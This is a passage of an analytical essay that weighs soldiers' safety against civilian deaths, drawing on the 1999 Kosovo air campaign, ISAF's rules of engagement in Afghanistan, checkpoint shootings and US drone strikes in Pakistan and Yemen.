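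At 11:48, a second F-16 dropped a bomb on some large vehicles beside a group of buildings. Then a third aircraft found a long column on a main road south-east of Djakovica. Its crew identified the column as a Yugoslav army convoy at 12:16 and bombed it three minutes later. More bombs fell over the next 25 minutes. At about 12:40, someone raised a doubt, saying that Yugoslav convoys were not usually so large, and at around 13:00 commanders seem to have suspended the attacks until they could verify the target.

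The people on the road were refugees travelling by tractor, cart and car. Human Rights Watch documented 73 civilian deaths. NATO at first said that its pilots had hit only military vehicles and suggested that Yugoslav forces had killed the civilians. Five days later it acknowledged that about a dozen aircraft had taken part in the attack and dropped nine bombs.

NATO confirmed that the pilots had looked at the target with the naked eye from 15,000 feet. It said that the vehicles' size, shape, colour, spacing and speed had made them look military, but conceded that they looked like tractors on the cockpit video. Most of the attacking aircraft were single-seat F-16s, whose pilots had to fly the jet and identify the target at the same time.

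Flying lower would probably have saved many of these people. The long column was on a main road in daylight, and a tractor pulling a trailer does not look much like an army truck through binoculars from a few thousand feet. Short's own remedy was based on the same assumption, and the committee thought that the crews could have benefited from a lower look early on. More than an hour passed between the first bomb and the attack on the long column, so they had time for one. Nardulli and colleagues doubted that flying lower would have helped pilots find Yugoslav forces in Kosovo's rough terrain, but those forces hid under trees and in villages, while the refugees were in the open.

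It is less clear what a pilot flying lower would have seen when looking at the first three vehicles. At least two witnesses told Human Rights Watch that military vehicles were among the refugees, and Yugoslavia's news agency reported that three policemen escorting the convoy had died. So a pilot at 5,000 feet might have seen a mix of military and civilian vehicles. Short later ordered pilots not to attack mixed convoys. If that order had been in force on 14 April, it could have prevented some of the bombing without anyone flying lower, because the crews' reports that day already suggested the convoy was mixed.

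### Critics, commander and tribunal

Human Rights Watch found no evidence of war crimes, but it concluded that NATO had broken international humanitarian law, partly by taking too few precautions to identify civilians when it attacked convoys. It said there was not enough evidence to tell whether flying high had caused mistakes across the campaign as a whole, but it concluded that altitude seemed to have kept a pilot from properly identifying the target in the Djakovica convoy attack.

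Amnesty International made a broader accusation. In Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?*, it accused NATO of serious violations in how it chose targets and methods of attack, whatever its intentions. Amnesty International's *NATO violations must be investigated* added that full respect for the laws of war could have "significantly reduced" civilian deaths. Levy's criticism goes back a step further, to the decision to fight without ground troops. Even the RAND study, which judged the campaign a clear victory, accepted that NATO had protected its pilots in a way that made civilian deaths more likely. (The US Army paid for the study and had an interest in showing the limits of air power.)

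Short told Air Force Magazine that the altitude floor gave his crews their best chance of surviving while still letting them use guided bombs accurately. He described the choice as balancing risk against benefit, and said that avoiding all losses was a goal but not an order from Clark. He also thought the Yugoslav army in Kosovo was the wrong target, because Milošević had already written it off and the many displaced people around it made mistakes inevitable. Before the war, Clark had urged him to "get down amongst them", but Short was especially unwilling to lose pilots over targets he saw little point in attacking.

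Short's low opinion of these targets weakens his case for the floor. If destroying a truck in Kosovo was not worth much risk to a pilot, it was not worth much risk to a family on a tractor either. Short could answer that he was following Clark's orders and would rather not have attacked the trucks at all. He wanted to hit Belgrade hard from the first night and cut off its power. That would have spared some Kosovo Albanians but put Serbian civilians, who had less to gain from NATO's campaign, in greater danger.

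After the convoy attack, Short made an exception that let pilots go below 15,000 feet to check a doubtful target, and NATO still lost no aircraft over Kosovo itself. Nobody has published how often pilots used this permission, so the record does not prove that low passes were safe, but it does suggest that Short could have allowed them from the start without heavy losses. Critics need only show that pilots should have taken a brief look before bombing a doubtful convoy, not that they should have flown the whole war at low altitude.

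The tribunal's committee had the narrower job of advising whether there was a basis for a criminal investigation. It worked only from documents, did not visit Yugoslavia, and got a general reply from NATO to its questions. It found nothing inherently unlawful in flying above the reach of air defences. It accepted that pilots at 15,000 feet might not be able to verify a target by eye, but thought modern technology had made up for this in the vast majority of cases. On the convoy, it concluded that neither the crews nor their commanders had been reckless enough to face criminal charges, and recommended no investigation of this or any other incident. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Says NATO Didn't Commit War Crimes* reported that the prosecutor, Carla del Ponte, took the same view before the Security Council.

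The committee was generous to NATO in writing that the attack stopped as soon as the crews became aware of civilians. By the committee's own timeline, about 20 minutes passed between the first recorded doubt and the order to stop, and bombs may have fallen in that time.

The committee's conclusion is still compatible with Human Rights Watch's, because an air force can take too few precautions without anyone committing a crime. The committee also said the law leaves unresolved how far a commander must endanger his own forces to limit civilian deaths. NATO's defenders therefore cannot cite the report as a ruling that the altitude floor struck the right balance.

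### How many deaths could altitude explain?

Flying at high altitude could have contributed to civilian deaths only where a crew mistook civilians or a civilian building for a military target. Five of the twelve deadliest incidents in Human Rights Watch's count might fit that description.

| Attack | Civilians killed | Would a lower look have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Djakovica convoy, 14 April | 73 | Probably, for many of them |
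| Bus at Lužane, 1 May | 39 | Unclear |
| Bus at Savine Vode, 3 May | 17 | Unclear |
| Refugees in woods at Koriša, 13 May | 48–87 | Doubtful |
| Sanatorium at Surdulica, 30 May | 23 | Unclear |

Together these attacks killed 200 to 239 people, or 41 to 45% of all civilian deaths. That is close to the largest share that flying lower might have prevented, though a few smaller attacks on roads might add to it. Only the convoy attack, with about 15% of the deaths, is good evidence that flying high endangered civilians. At Koriša, the bombs fell at about 11:30 at night on a wooded area where NATO had seen artillery and an armoured vehicle. Hundreds of displaced people were sleeping there, and one survivor said that Yugoslav police had forced them to stay as human shields. Human Rights Watch faulted NATO for not checking properly, but a jet flying lower in the dark might well have missed them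 too. At Surdulica, the pilot apparently mistook the sanatorium for a military site in the town, an error that better maps or intelligence might have prevented.

Other deaths had little to do with altitude. Human Rights Watch counted 20 people killed on a passenger train in the attacks on the Grdelica railway bridge. The crew had launched the first bomb from miles away and were watching the bridge on a small screen. The committee estimated that they had less than seven or eight seconds to react once the train appeared. The crew then attacked the bridge again, and committee members disagreed about whether that was reckless. The crew could have avoided the second strike by waiting, whatever their altitude. NATO also deliberately bombed Serbian state television in Belgrade, killing 16 people, and Amnesty International called the attack a war crime.

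Cluster bombs, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, killed between 90 and 150 people, although the higher figure may include some of the dead at Koriša. NATO could have prevented many of these deaths by keeping such bombs away from towns, without putting its pilots in more danger.

In a press release, Human Rights Watch (2000) attributed a third of the incidents and more than half of the deaths to attacks on illegitimate or questionable targets. In its full report, those are the shares of incidents and deaths that occurred in Kosovo, so Human Rights Watch seems to have confused the two in the press release. This matters for the argument about altitude because Kosovo was where pilots were hunting for vehicles and troops, and where misidentifying a target was most likely to kill people.

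### Were the Kosovo Albanians left unprotected?

The refusal to invade explains few, if any, of the roughly 500 deaths in Human Rights Watch's count, which covers only people killed by bombs. The victims of that refusal would be the thousands of Kosovo Albanians whom Yugoslav forces killed during the campaign. People died in both ways at Dubrava prison. NATO bombs killed at least 19 prisoners there on 21 May. Over the following days, guards and police murdered at least 76 more, a higher toll than the convoy attack's, and the Yugoslav government blamed NATO for these deaths.

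There is good evidence that bombing did not protect people on the ground. Nardulli and colleagues concluded that Yugoslav forces carried out large-scale ethnic cleansing in April with little interference and more than tripled in number in Kosovo during the fighting. With no army facing them, they could spread out and hide. Short agreed that air power had failed to stop the expulsions and said he had never expected it to.

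An invasion would not necessarily have stopped them. Clark thought he would need about 175,000 troops, and American and British planners were working towards an attack in September, which would have been months too late for most of the victims. To protect people in April, NATO would have needed an army on the border before the war began, and its Secretary General had told Clark that member governments were not ready even to discuss one. An invasion would also have killed some civilians, especially if troops had used artillery to protect themselves in villages.

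A more defensible, modest criticism is that Clinton should not have publicly ruled out an invasion, because doing so told Milošević that he had only to endure the bombing. Nardulli and colleagues thought the growing prospect of a ground attack in late May probably helped persuade him to give in. If so, maintaining the threat from the start might have shortened the war and saved people from both the bombs and the Yugoslav police, perhaps without risking any soldiers in combat. But nobody can say how many people it would have saved, and Berger may have been right that even the threat would have split the alliance.

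### Could an uncrewed aircraft have flown lower?

The US Army flew Hunter drones over southern Kosovo from a base in Macedonia. Hunters could not climb above 15,000 feet, the minimum height Short had set for his pilots, so they flew at or below it. The Army lost several to malfunctions and anti-aircraft fire and kept flying them.

The Hunters used cameras to find targets and assess damage. The unit started with four aircraft, enough for about 12 hours of coverage a day, and icing was a problem until mid-May. When the Army's radars in Albania located a Yugoslav gun, the report reached air headquarters in about two minutes, but getting a strike aircraft to the spot took at least three hours.

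That delay would have mattered less at Djakovica because the jets were already overhead, and someone watching a drone's video would only have had to radio them to stop. Hunter drones were passing information to air headquarters by about that time. If one had been free to follow the column for the hour before the main attack, its operators would have had a good chance of recognising the tractors, and the worst likely loss would have been the drone.

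But someone would have had to study the video and have the authority to call off the attack. The jets' own cameras had already recorded vehicles that looked like tractors, and the pilots bombed them anyway.

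## What happened in Afghanistan when troops were told to hold their fire?

Afghanistan is a more direct test than Kosovo of how much sparing civilians endangers soldiers, because NATO had tens of thousands of troops in and around Afghan villages. Its commanders rewrote the rules on when to fire several times during the war. They also began reliably counting the civilians their own troops killed and wounded.

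### McChrystal's directive

On 4 May 2009, aircraft supporting troops in a firefight in Farah province killed many civilians. General Stanley McChrystal took command of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in June and issued a tactical directive on 2 July. ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* reproduces the published parts. McChrystal told commanders to limit air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds, the walled homes where many Afghan families live. He wrote that the Taliban could not beat ISAF militarily, "but we can defeat ourselves". He conceded that limiting fire would put his troops at some risk, but he thought that alienating the population would put them at far more.

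Before the directive, the leader of a patrol under fire from a farmhouse could ask for an aircraft to bomb the house, even with a family inside, as long as the strike was proportionate. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009), an American military news report, explained that afterwards the patrol could break contact and wait the fighters out. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that McChrystal wanted to reserve close air support, meaning air strikes to help troops in a fight, for those in imminent danger of being overrun. The commander could still have the house bombed in self-defence if the patrol was pinned down and had no other way to deal with the threat, though the exact conditions are secret.

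The directive therefore made the most difference to patrols that could leave. They had to give up the fight instead of bombing the farmhouse, but they were not required to storm it. Withdrawing could be dangerous, though the main drawback was that the fighters might get away.

Some evidence supported a special rule for houses. In June 2009, US Air Force analysts matched 25 incidents documented by Human Rights Watch with 64 American air strikes. Sarah Sewall, a Harvard scholar who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, reported in *Chasing Success* (2016) that strikes on buildings had a considerably higher rate of civilian casualties, presumably because aircrews cannot see who is under a roof.

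McChrystal's approach became known as "courageous restraint". Major General Nick Carter, the British commander in southern Afghanistan, proposed a medal for it, but the idea never won wide support. In *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (2017), Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro gave an example from January 2010 in Garmsir, a district in Helmand province. After hearing a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran, a crowd threw rocks and bricks at a line of Marines, several of whom suffered concussions. The rules of engagement allowed the Marines to respond with more force, but they did not, and the crowd eventually went home. In the following months, their battalion was among the best in the country at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told the Marines where the bombs were.

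Concern for civilians had not been enough to bring about such a change earlier. *From Principle to Practice*, a study of American strategy in Afghanistan, concluded that US forces seriously tried to reduce the harm from air strikes only when their doctrine called for winning over the population. The study detected little immediate effect from years of pressure by humanitarian organisations.

### Petraeus, Allen and the later loosening

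General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010. Troops had complained that the rules kept them from defending themselves, and some of the complaints had reached Congress. Petraeus decided that the directive was generally sound but that lower-ranking officers had been adding their own restrictions. His version took effect on 1 August and forbade them to do so without his approval. The published text, in ISAF's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010), describes protecting troops as a "moral imperative" equal to protecting Afghan civilians.

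The new version made it harder for the patrol outside the farmhouse to have the house bombed or shelled. The commander approving the strike first had to determine that no civilians were present. If he could not tell, he could not approve it, except under two secret conditions that concerned the risk to ISAF and Afghan troops. The new version was also looser in one way, because cautious headquarters could no longer add conditions of their own. Felter and Shapiro thought Petraeus was trying to shift the balance of risk back towards protecting soldiers.

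His successor, General John Allen, went further to protect civilians. Allen's November 2011 directive (ISAF, 2011) told troops to presume that every Afghan was a civilian and every compound a civilian home until it was clear otherwise. Troops kept the right to defend themselves.

The US loosened its rules again in 2017, when Defense Secretary James Mattis told Congress that US aircraft, including drones, could now attack Taliban fighters who were nowhere near friendly troops. The UN mission in Afghanistan counted 700 civilians killed by American-led and Afghan air strikes in 2019. A news report reprinted by the ICRC put the number killed in aerial operations in 2012 at 126. American aircraft were dropping far more bombs by 2019, so the looser rules explain only part of the difference. The change also provides little evidence about protecting soldiers, since its purpose was to let aircraft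 attack where no soldiers were in danger.

### How much did civilian deaths fall?

The UN mission attributed 828 civilian deaths in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010 to pro-government forces, which include Afghan as well as foreign troops. Felter and Shapiro report a 28% fall for the year after McChrystal's orders. That matches the fall between the UN's totals for 2008 and 2009. If their figure comes from those totals, half of the "after" period came before he issued the directive.

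Casualty totals also depend on how much fighting there is, so Felter and Shapiro divided ISAF's own count of civilians killed or wounded by the number of combat incidents. ISAF caused about 0.04 civilian casualties per incident before the directive and about 0.02 after it. The rate for insurgents stayed at roughly 0.15, which suggests that ISAF's rate fell because its troops changed their behaviour, rather than because fighting became less dangerous for bystanders.

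But the fall began in late May, before McChrystal had taken command and more than a month before the directive. Felter and Shapiro credit his early emphasis on civilian casualties. The shock of the Farah bombing probably contributed too. In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis report for the US Joint Staff, Larry Lewis identifies that bombing as the event that set off the reforms. He also notes that ISAF had no reliable counts until 2009, so there are only a few months of good data from before the change.

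Restraint may also have led to some civilian deaths. Felter and Shapiro thought that holding back firepower protected the Taliban as well, and that this was "likely a contributing factor" in the rise in total civilian deaths. By their figures, insurgents and ISAF together harmed about 19 civilians per 100 combat incidents before the directive (15 by insurgents and 4 by ISAF) and 17 afterwards. A rise in the insurgents' rate from 15 to 17 would have cancelled the gain. The rate does not seem to have risen that much, but surviving fighters could still have done more harm by starting more fights.

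### Did killing civilians lead to more attacks on soldiers?

McChrystal reasoned that soldiers who spared civilians would face fewer attacks later. In April 2010, an ISAF advisory team told senior commanders that insurgent attacks stayed higher for 14 weeks after ISAF killed civilians. In a working paper that year, Luke Condra, Felter, Radha Iyengar and Shapiro compared Afghan districts with similar past trends in violence. They estimated that a typical incident in which ISAF harmed civilians led to six more violent incidents over the next six weeks in a district of average size. They attributed the increase to revenge, because it was local and took time to appear.

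They found no similar lasting effect in Iraq, though related research that Felter and Shapiro summarised did find a smaller effect there. A typical incident was followed by about two extra attacks over two weeks in the average district, and by 1.6 fewer tips to coalition forces across the province in the next week. In Afghanistan, survey research cited in *Recounting the Dead*, an analysis of the civilian casualties ISAF caused, found that people harmed by ISAF supported it less, while those harmed by the Taliban did not turn against the Taliban as much. But Afghans did respond to insurgent violence by giving intelligence to security forces, as Wright, Condra and colleagues showed from declassified military records in *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*.

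Matching districts by their past violence is sensible, but it can't rule out every other explanation. If ISAF was about to begin a long offensive in a district, its first battles might kill civilians and its later ones would add to the count of violent incidents, even if nobody was seeking revenge. The Afghan findings make McChrystal's argument credible, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how many attacks are prevented for each civilian spared.

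### The soldiers' complaints

Many soldiers thought the rules were getting people killed. A Ranger company commander told Felter and Shapiro about a platoon that took fire from a two-storey compound with thick walls. One Ranger was seriously wounded. The platoon fired machine guns, grenades and several anti-tank rounds at the building, but the shooting from it continued, so they asked for a missile from an Apache helicopter overhead. Headquarters refused and told them to withdraw. A British sergeant in Helmand accepted that troops had killed too many civilians in the past, but complained that "our hands are tied".

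The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay on military ethics gives two more cases. An American patrol under rifle and rocket fire asked for artillery, and its headquarters refused because civilians were nearby. The patrol then asked for smoke shells to hide its retreat. The gunners were afraid of hitting someone and fired them a kilometre from where the patrol wanted them, so the smoke did not hide the retreat. In the other case, Marines watching men who appeared to be burying roadside bombs were not allowed to attack them, because machine guns or helicopters would almost certainly have caused harm in the nearby settlement.

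The worst case was the battle of Ganjgal, in Kunar province near the Pakistani border, on 8 September 2009. Insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and American advisers who were walking to a village to meet its elders. The advisers radioed repeatedly for artillery and smoke, but officers at a nearby headquarters refused most of the requests. Helicopters took more than an hour to arrive. Three Marines, a Navy medic and several Afghan soldiers died in the ambush, and an American soldier later died of his wounds.

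Critics blamed McChrystal's directive, but military investigators mainly blamed negligent leadership at the headquarters, and the Army reprimanded officers there. The directive's exception for self-defence seems to have been written for exactly this situation, in which troops were surrounded and some attackers were firing from slopes outside the village. But that does not fully clear the directive, because if a general makes officers afraid of killing civilians, some of them will refuse fire that he would have approved. One Ranger commander told Felter and Shapiro that his men complied largely because they feared getting their unit into trouble. Petraeus found that officers had been adding their own restrictions. This kind of overcaution is a drawback of a strict rule, even when the rule's author did not intend it.

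Self-defence is also hard to define. Gary Corn (2016), a US Army lawyer, described in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* how the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan blurred the difference between defending oneself and attacking the enemy. He wrote that many American soldiers believe they have a natural right of self-preservation that overrides their commanders' limits on force. He thought they were mistaken, because soldiers use force on the state's behalf and not as private individuals.

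### Did restraint cost soldiers' lives?

Lewis had studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for four years, partly with Sewall in the Joint Civilian Casualty Study of 2010. In the 2013 paper for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, he called ISAF's efforts a "win-win", with no apparent loss of effectiveness or increase in friendly casualties, but he did not publish the calculation behind this finding. Sewall also wrote that her field research had shown that protecting civilians does not necessarily put troops at greater risk.

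In War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, Christopher Kolenda, a former battalion-level commander who advised three ISAF commanders, compared American deaths in ground fighting per deployed soldier. He reasoned that if restraint led to soldiers' deaths, those deaths would come in firefights, because that is when soldiers call for air strikes and artillery.

| Period | American deaths in ground fighting, per deployed soldier |
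|---|---|
| 2006 to 2012 | down 7% |
| 2010 to 2011 | down 26% |
| 2010 to 2012 | down 22% |

Between 2010 and 2012, Afghan civilian deaths caused by international forces also fell, by 41%. But the rate of soldiers' deaths had first risen sharply in about 2009 and 2010, when the tightest rules arrived. Kolenda thought the troop surge was the most likely explanation. President Barack Obama was sending tens of thousands more soldiers to Afghanistan, and many had to fight their way into Taliban strongholds in Helmand, Kandahar and Wardak.

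A hypothetical example shows how much a larger army and a shift toward dangerous districts could raise deaths. Suppose two soldiers per 1,000 die each year in quiet districts and ten per 1,000 die in strongholds. An army of 30,000 with a fifth of its troops in strongholds loses 108 soldiers a year, or 3.6 per 1,000. If it grows to 90,000 and puts three-fifths of them in strongholds, it loses 612 a year, or 6.8 per 1,000. Deaths rise almost sixfold and the death rate nearly doubles, even though no district has become more dangerous and the rules of engagement have not changed.

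The surge is a good reason not to blame the spike on McChrystal, but it also weakens the evidence in his favour. Once troops had taken the strongholds, their death rate would probably have fallen under almost any rules. Critics could also point out that the rate fell after Petraeus stopped officers from adding restrictions. Separating these explanations would require comparing similar units fighting in similar places under different rules, which the national averages do not allow.

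Kolenda's measure also leaves out bomb deaths, because it covers only firefights. If the men whom the Marines were not allowed to attack did bury bombs, and one of the bombs later killed a soldier, his figures would not include that death. But they also miss the bomb deaths that tips like those in Garmsir prevented.

*The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm*, a report that Kolenda wrote with two colleagues for the Open Society Foundations, rejects the claim that protecting civilians put American forces at great risk, on the grounds that no empirical evidence supports it. This is reasonable if "great risk" means a large rise in deaths across the whole force. It does not rule out a smaller increase, perhaps a few dozen deaths, which would be hard to detect during the surge. Most of the people who found that restraint added little risk for troops knew the subject well but were not neutral, because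 they had helped to design or run the policy. Kolenda advised McChrystal, Felter led ISAF's advisory team and Sewall had helped to revise American counterinsurgency doctrine.

The stories and the averages can both be true. A rule can put a particular patrol in much greater danger while preventing attacks on other soldiers. A father whose son died at Ganjgal can point to a death the rule may have caused, but nobody can identify the soldiers it saved, because the attacks on them never happened.

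### Checkpoints and convoys

Soldiers at a checkpoint or beside a convoy have a few seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb. They signal to the driver, perhaps with lights, flares or warning shots, and shoot at the car if it keeps coming. The military calls this escalation of force. Drivers may fail to stop because they do not see the signal or do not understand it.

According to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, these shootings were the main cause of civilian casualties in Iraq during the insurgency. They killed or wounded more than 500 civilians in the first half of 2005. The highest figure for a similar period in Afghanistan was roughly 60. Lewis cautioned that traffic, roads and the location of bases differed between the two countries. The best-known victims in Iraq were the Italian journalist Giuliana Sgrena and her rescuers. American soldiers fired on their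 car as the rescuers were bringing her to safety.

These figures include every escalation-of-force shooting, whatever the soldiers feared, so they set an upper limit on the harm that fear of suicide bombers caused at checkpoints and in convoys. That fear probably accounted for a large share of the harm, since soldiers fear a car that fails to stop mainly because it might explode. In March 2010, McChrystal told his troops that they had shot an amazing number of people in such incidents and that, to his knowledge, none had proved to be a threat. His remark covered only the people soldiers shot, so it does not show that there were no bombers.

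A made-up example shows why so many of these shootings are mistakes. Suppose 1,000 cars ignore the first signal at a checkpoint, one of them carries a bomb, and 950 of the innocent drivers brake within the next three seconds. Soldiers who fire at once shoot at 999 innocent cars, but only 49 if they wait three seconds. Waiting also lets a bomber driving at 40 kilometres an hour get about 33 metres closer before they fire.

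When soldiers are at the barrier, their lives may depend on those 33 metres. If only a robot is at the barrier and everyone else is well back, the army can wait longer and risk only the robot. It could also send the robot ahead to give the signals and look inside the car. That would remove much of the reason for these shootings, unless the robot's designers or commanders treated any threat to the machine as grounds to fire. Whether the law allows a machine to fire to protect itself is a separate question.

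Cheaper changes also help. Lewis recommended lasers that dazzle a driver without injuring him, and sights powerful enough to tell a rifle from a long-handled tool. He also recommended "tactical patience", the officers' term for waiting for more information when it is safe. Some of the commanders' guidance had made things worse by accidentally removing non-lethal options. The lessons from Iraq's checkpoints do not seem to have reached Afghanistan, so troops there had to learn them again.

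Taking soldiers out of danger would not end these mistakes. Lewis found that misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, often because troops thought they saw hostile intent. One of his examples is an air strike on people digging beside a road that soldiers used. The aircrew were probably in little danger themselves, but they were afraid for the soldiers who would drive down the road later, and a drone operator would have the same fear.

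### What did soldiers' risk buy?

ISAF harmed about two fewer civilians per 100 combat incidents after the change than before it. If restraint led to one extra soldier killed or wounded per 100 incidents, it spared two civilians for each soldier harmed, and if it led to one per 400 incidents, it spared eight. Nobody has separated the effect of restraint on military casualties from the effects of the surge, so the Afghan data cannot show the ratio that Luban wanted commanders to use.

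Holding fire might even have reduced the number of soldiers killed overall. Suppose that harming civilians leads to six more attacks, as Condra and his colleagues estimated, and that one attack in 50 kills a soldier. Avoiding the harm would then save 6 ÷ 50 = 0.12 soldiers on average. A patrol could accept up to a 12% chance of losing one of its members to avoid the harm without increasing the army's expected losses. The one-in-50 figure is invented, but whatever the real figure, the patrol takes the risk on the day, while the benefit goes mostly to other soldiers over the following weeks. This may be why McChrystal found that units which had spent a long time among the local population accepted the policy most readily.

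Much of the improvement may have required no extra danger to troops. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024), published by CNA, the research organisation where Lewis worked, argues that reducing civilian harm involves better planning and use of data as well as restraint. Lewis found, for example, that operations with Afghan partners tended to cause fewer civilian casualties than those international forces conducted alone. An army that starts with such measures will spare many civilians at little risk to its soldiers, but after it has used them up, sparing each further civilian may require its soldiers to take more risk.

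The Afghan record is also a poor guide to the choice between bombing a building and sending soldiers into it, which Walzer disputed with Kasher and Yadlin. McChrystal mostly told patrols to walk away from a farmhouse with Taliban inside if they could. They could do that because the Taliban in one house rarely mattered much to the outcome of the war, and there would usually be another chance to fight them. An army that has to take the building that day must still choose between bombing it and sending soldiers in.

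## Have drones, which put no crew in danger, been safer for civilians?

Soldiers in Afghanistan sometimes put themselves in danger by holding their fire. An armed drone's pilot and camera operator can hold fire safely because they work from a control room that may be on another continent. If fear makes people shoot too soon, drone crews should harm fewer civilians than soldiers or pilots whom the enemy can shoot at. The United States carried out its first drone strike in 2001, so there is a long record to check this against.

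### What a crew in no danger can do

Schmitt (2012), in *Unmanned Combat Aircraft Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, described the two armed drones the United States was then flying. The Predator could stay in the air for 40 hours, though a typical mission lasted 24, and its infrared camera worked at night. It usually carried two Hellfire missiles. Engineers had designed the Hellfire to punch forward into vehicles, so people standing a short distance from the impact often escaped. The larger Reaper carried more missiles and could also drop guided bombs.

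Commanders, intelligence analysts and troops on the ground could watch the drone's video, and military lawyers were available to advise. In Afghanistan, the crew needed approval to fire from a senior officer in an operations centre or, in some cases, a ground commander fighting nearby. A crew with doubts could therefore keep watching, ask someone else to look, or wait until a car had left a crowded street.

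The normal process for planning an attack took about 48 hours, which allowed time for a formal estimate of civilian harm. But Schmitt wrote that most drone attacks in Afghanistan did not go through that process, because the target had only just appeared or might soon leave.

### Lewis's tenfold difference

Larry Lewis, the analyst who studied ISAF's civilian casualties, also compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan. According to CNA, where he worked, he found that a drone attack in 2010 and 2011 was ten times as likely to harm civilians as an attack by a crewed aircraft. The records he used and the two rates behind the ratio are classified.

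In Afghanistan, a drone attack was ten times as likely to harm civilians as an attack by a crewed fighter, according to a message from Lewis published in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. Lewis was correcting a news report, quoted in the same blog's *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), that drones had caused ten times more civilian casualties than crewed fighters. When an attack did harm civilians, the number of casualties was about the same for both kinds of aircraft, and drones made far fewer attacks. With invented numbers, if 1% of 1,000 jet attacks and 10% of 100 drone attacks harm civilians, each kind of aircraft is responsible for ten harmful attacks.

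To find out why drones did worse, Lewis reconstructed each attack that had harmed civilians. *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) lists the main causes. Drone operators and analysts had too little training in telling civilians from fighters. Those involved were spread across several bases, and often one of them knew something that would have stopped the attack if shared. Crews also saw little of the area around the target. When a small missile failed to kill the target, they fired again, sometimes after other people had come to help.

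None of these causes has much to do with fear, and some come from the drone's supposed advantages. When more people watch the video, information can get lost in more places. A small missile spares the neighbours, but it may take a second one to kill the target.

Without the classified records, nobody can check whether drones and jets made similar attacks. Jets often bomb fighters who are shooting at troops, and the troops can tell the pilot where the fire is coming from. If drones more often attacked people whom analysts had judged from their movements to be insurgents, drones would have a worse record even with equally careful crews. A drone can also stay and film after an attack, so its crew may discover civilian deaths that a jet's crew would never hear about. These differences could explain part of a tenfold gap, though probably not all of it. Lewis would not assume the ratio would be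 the same elsewhere.

In *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, Zenko and Wolf reported an even larger gap, of about thirty times. They took their figures for crewed aircraft from the air wars in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, and their figures for drones from groups that track strikes in places such as Pakistan and Yemen. The countries, targets and counting methods all differed, so their ratio is much weaker evidence than Lewis's.

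### Strikes with no troops to protect

Pakistan is a better place to test whether safety makes an attacker more careful, because the United States had no army fighting on the ground there for its drones to protect. Using the lowest estimates of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, Lewis and Vavrichek found that 73 of the 384 strikes there up to August 2014 (19%) killed civilians, and that at least 416 civilians died.

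The record in Pakistan then improved sharply, and the Bureau found no confirmed civilian deaths there in 2013 or 2014. In May 2013, President Obama announced that before any strike there must be "near-certainty" that it would not kill or injure civilians. The rule cannot fully explain the improvement, because the improvement began months before his speech and strikes had also become much rarer. But the rule did not apply in Afghanistan, where the same kinds of aircraft were used and reported civilian deaths from drones rose steeply in 2013, according to Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones*.

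The zeros are uncertain because reporters could not easily reach the places where the missiles fell, but they are more believable than earlier official claims. John Brennan, then Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in June 2011 that drones had not caused "a single collateral death" in a year. Lawfare compared this with the Bureau's estimates of 84 to 193 civilian deaths in 2010 and 52 to 146 in 2011. The zeros ended in January 2015, when a strike in Pakistan killed two hostages whom the CIA did not know were there.

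Yemen points the other way. Lewis and Vavrichek compared strikes that the Bureau had confirmed as drone strikes with all other American operations there.

| Operations in Yemen | Total | Operations that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed drone strikes | 69 | 19 (27.5%) | 124 |
| Other operations | 107 | 8 (7.5%) | 28 |

The table seems to contain a mistake. Lewis and Vavrichek mention one attack in 2009 that killed 44 civilians, which is more than the total for "other operations", so they must have counted it as a drone strike. It was probably the attack on the village of al-Majalah that December, which the United States carried out with cruise missiles. Moving it to the other row makes drone strikes less deadly per harmful attack (4.4 deaths against 8), but they remain about three times as likely to kill civilians at all. Even that gap may be too large, because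 some of the "other" operations may have been drone strikes, and reporters may have worked harder to identify the aircraft when civilians had died.

Pakistan offers the most useful evidence on how crew safety affects civilians. Drone crews there were just as safe in the years when they killed hundreds of civilians as they were after they stopped. Their safety probably helped them to stop, because it let them wait as long as strict rules required.

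### Uruzgan, February 2010

Early on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team landed with Afghan soldiers and police in western Uruzgan province, in southern Afghanistan. They planned to search the area after daybreak. While they waited, they received intelligence that insurgents were about to attack. A Predator drone's crew in Nevada then saw two SUVs driving towards the team and assumed that the people inside were fighters.

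The crew watched for about three and a half hours as the SUVs changed direction several times and stopped so the passengers could pray. A pickup truck joined the SUVs, and the crew decided it was hostile too, through what they called "guilt by association". By then the vehicles were about 12 kilometres from the American team.

Analysts in Florida were studying the same video. They had the training to interpret it, but they could only type messages to the Predator crew, who spoke to the team by radio. According to Lewis and Vavrichek, the crew repeatedly changed what the analysts had written:

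| What the analysts reported | What the Predator crew said |
|---|---|
| Several children, or "adolescents" | "Teenagers", and later "military-aged males" |
| The vehicles seemed to be leaving | They might be moving round the team's flank |
| No report of two weapons in one particular vehicle | The analysts had seen two weapons in it |

One crew member said, "I really doubt that 'children' call", and someone said the truck "would make a beautiful target". Geographical Imaginations describes how commanders had begun to arrange for helicopters to stop the vehicles and find out who was inside, but two armed helicopters attacked first. Nobody had told their pilots about the children. After the first missiles and rockets, the pilots saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested they were women, and stopped firing.

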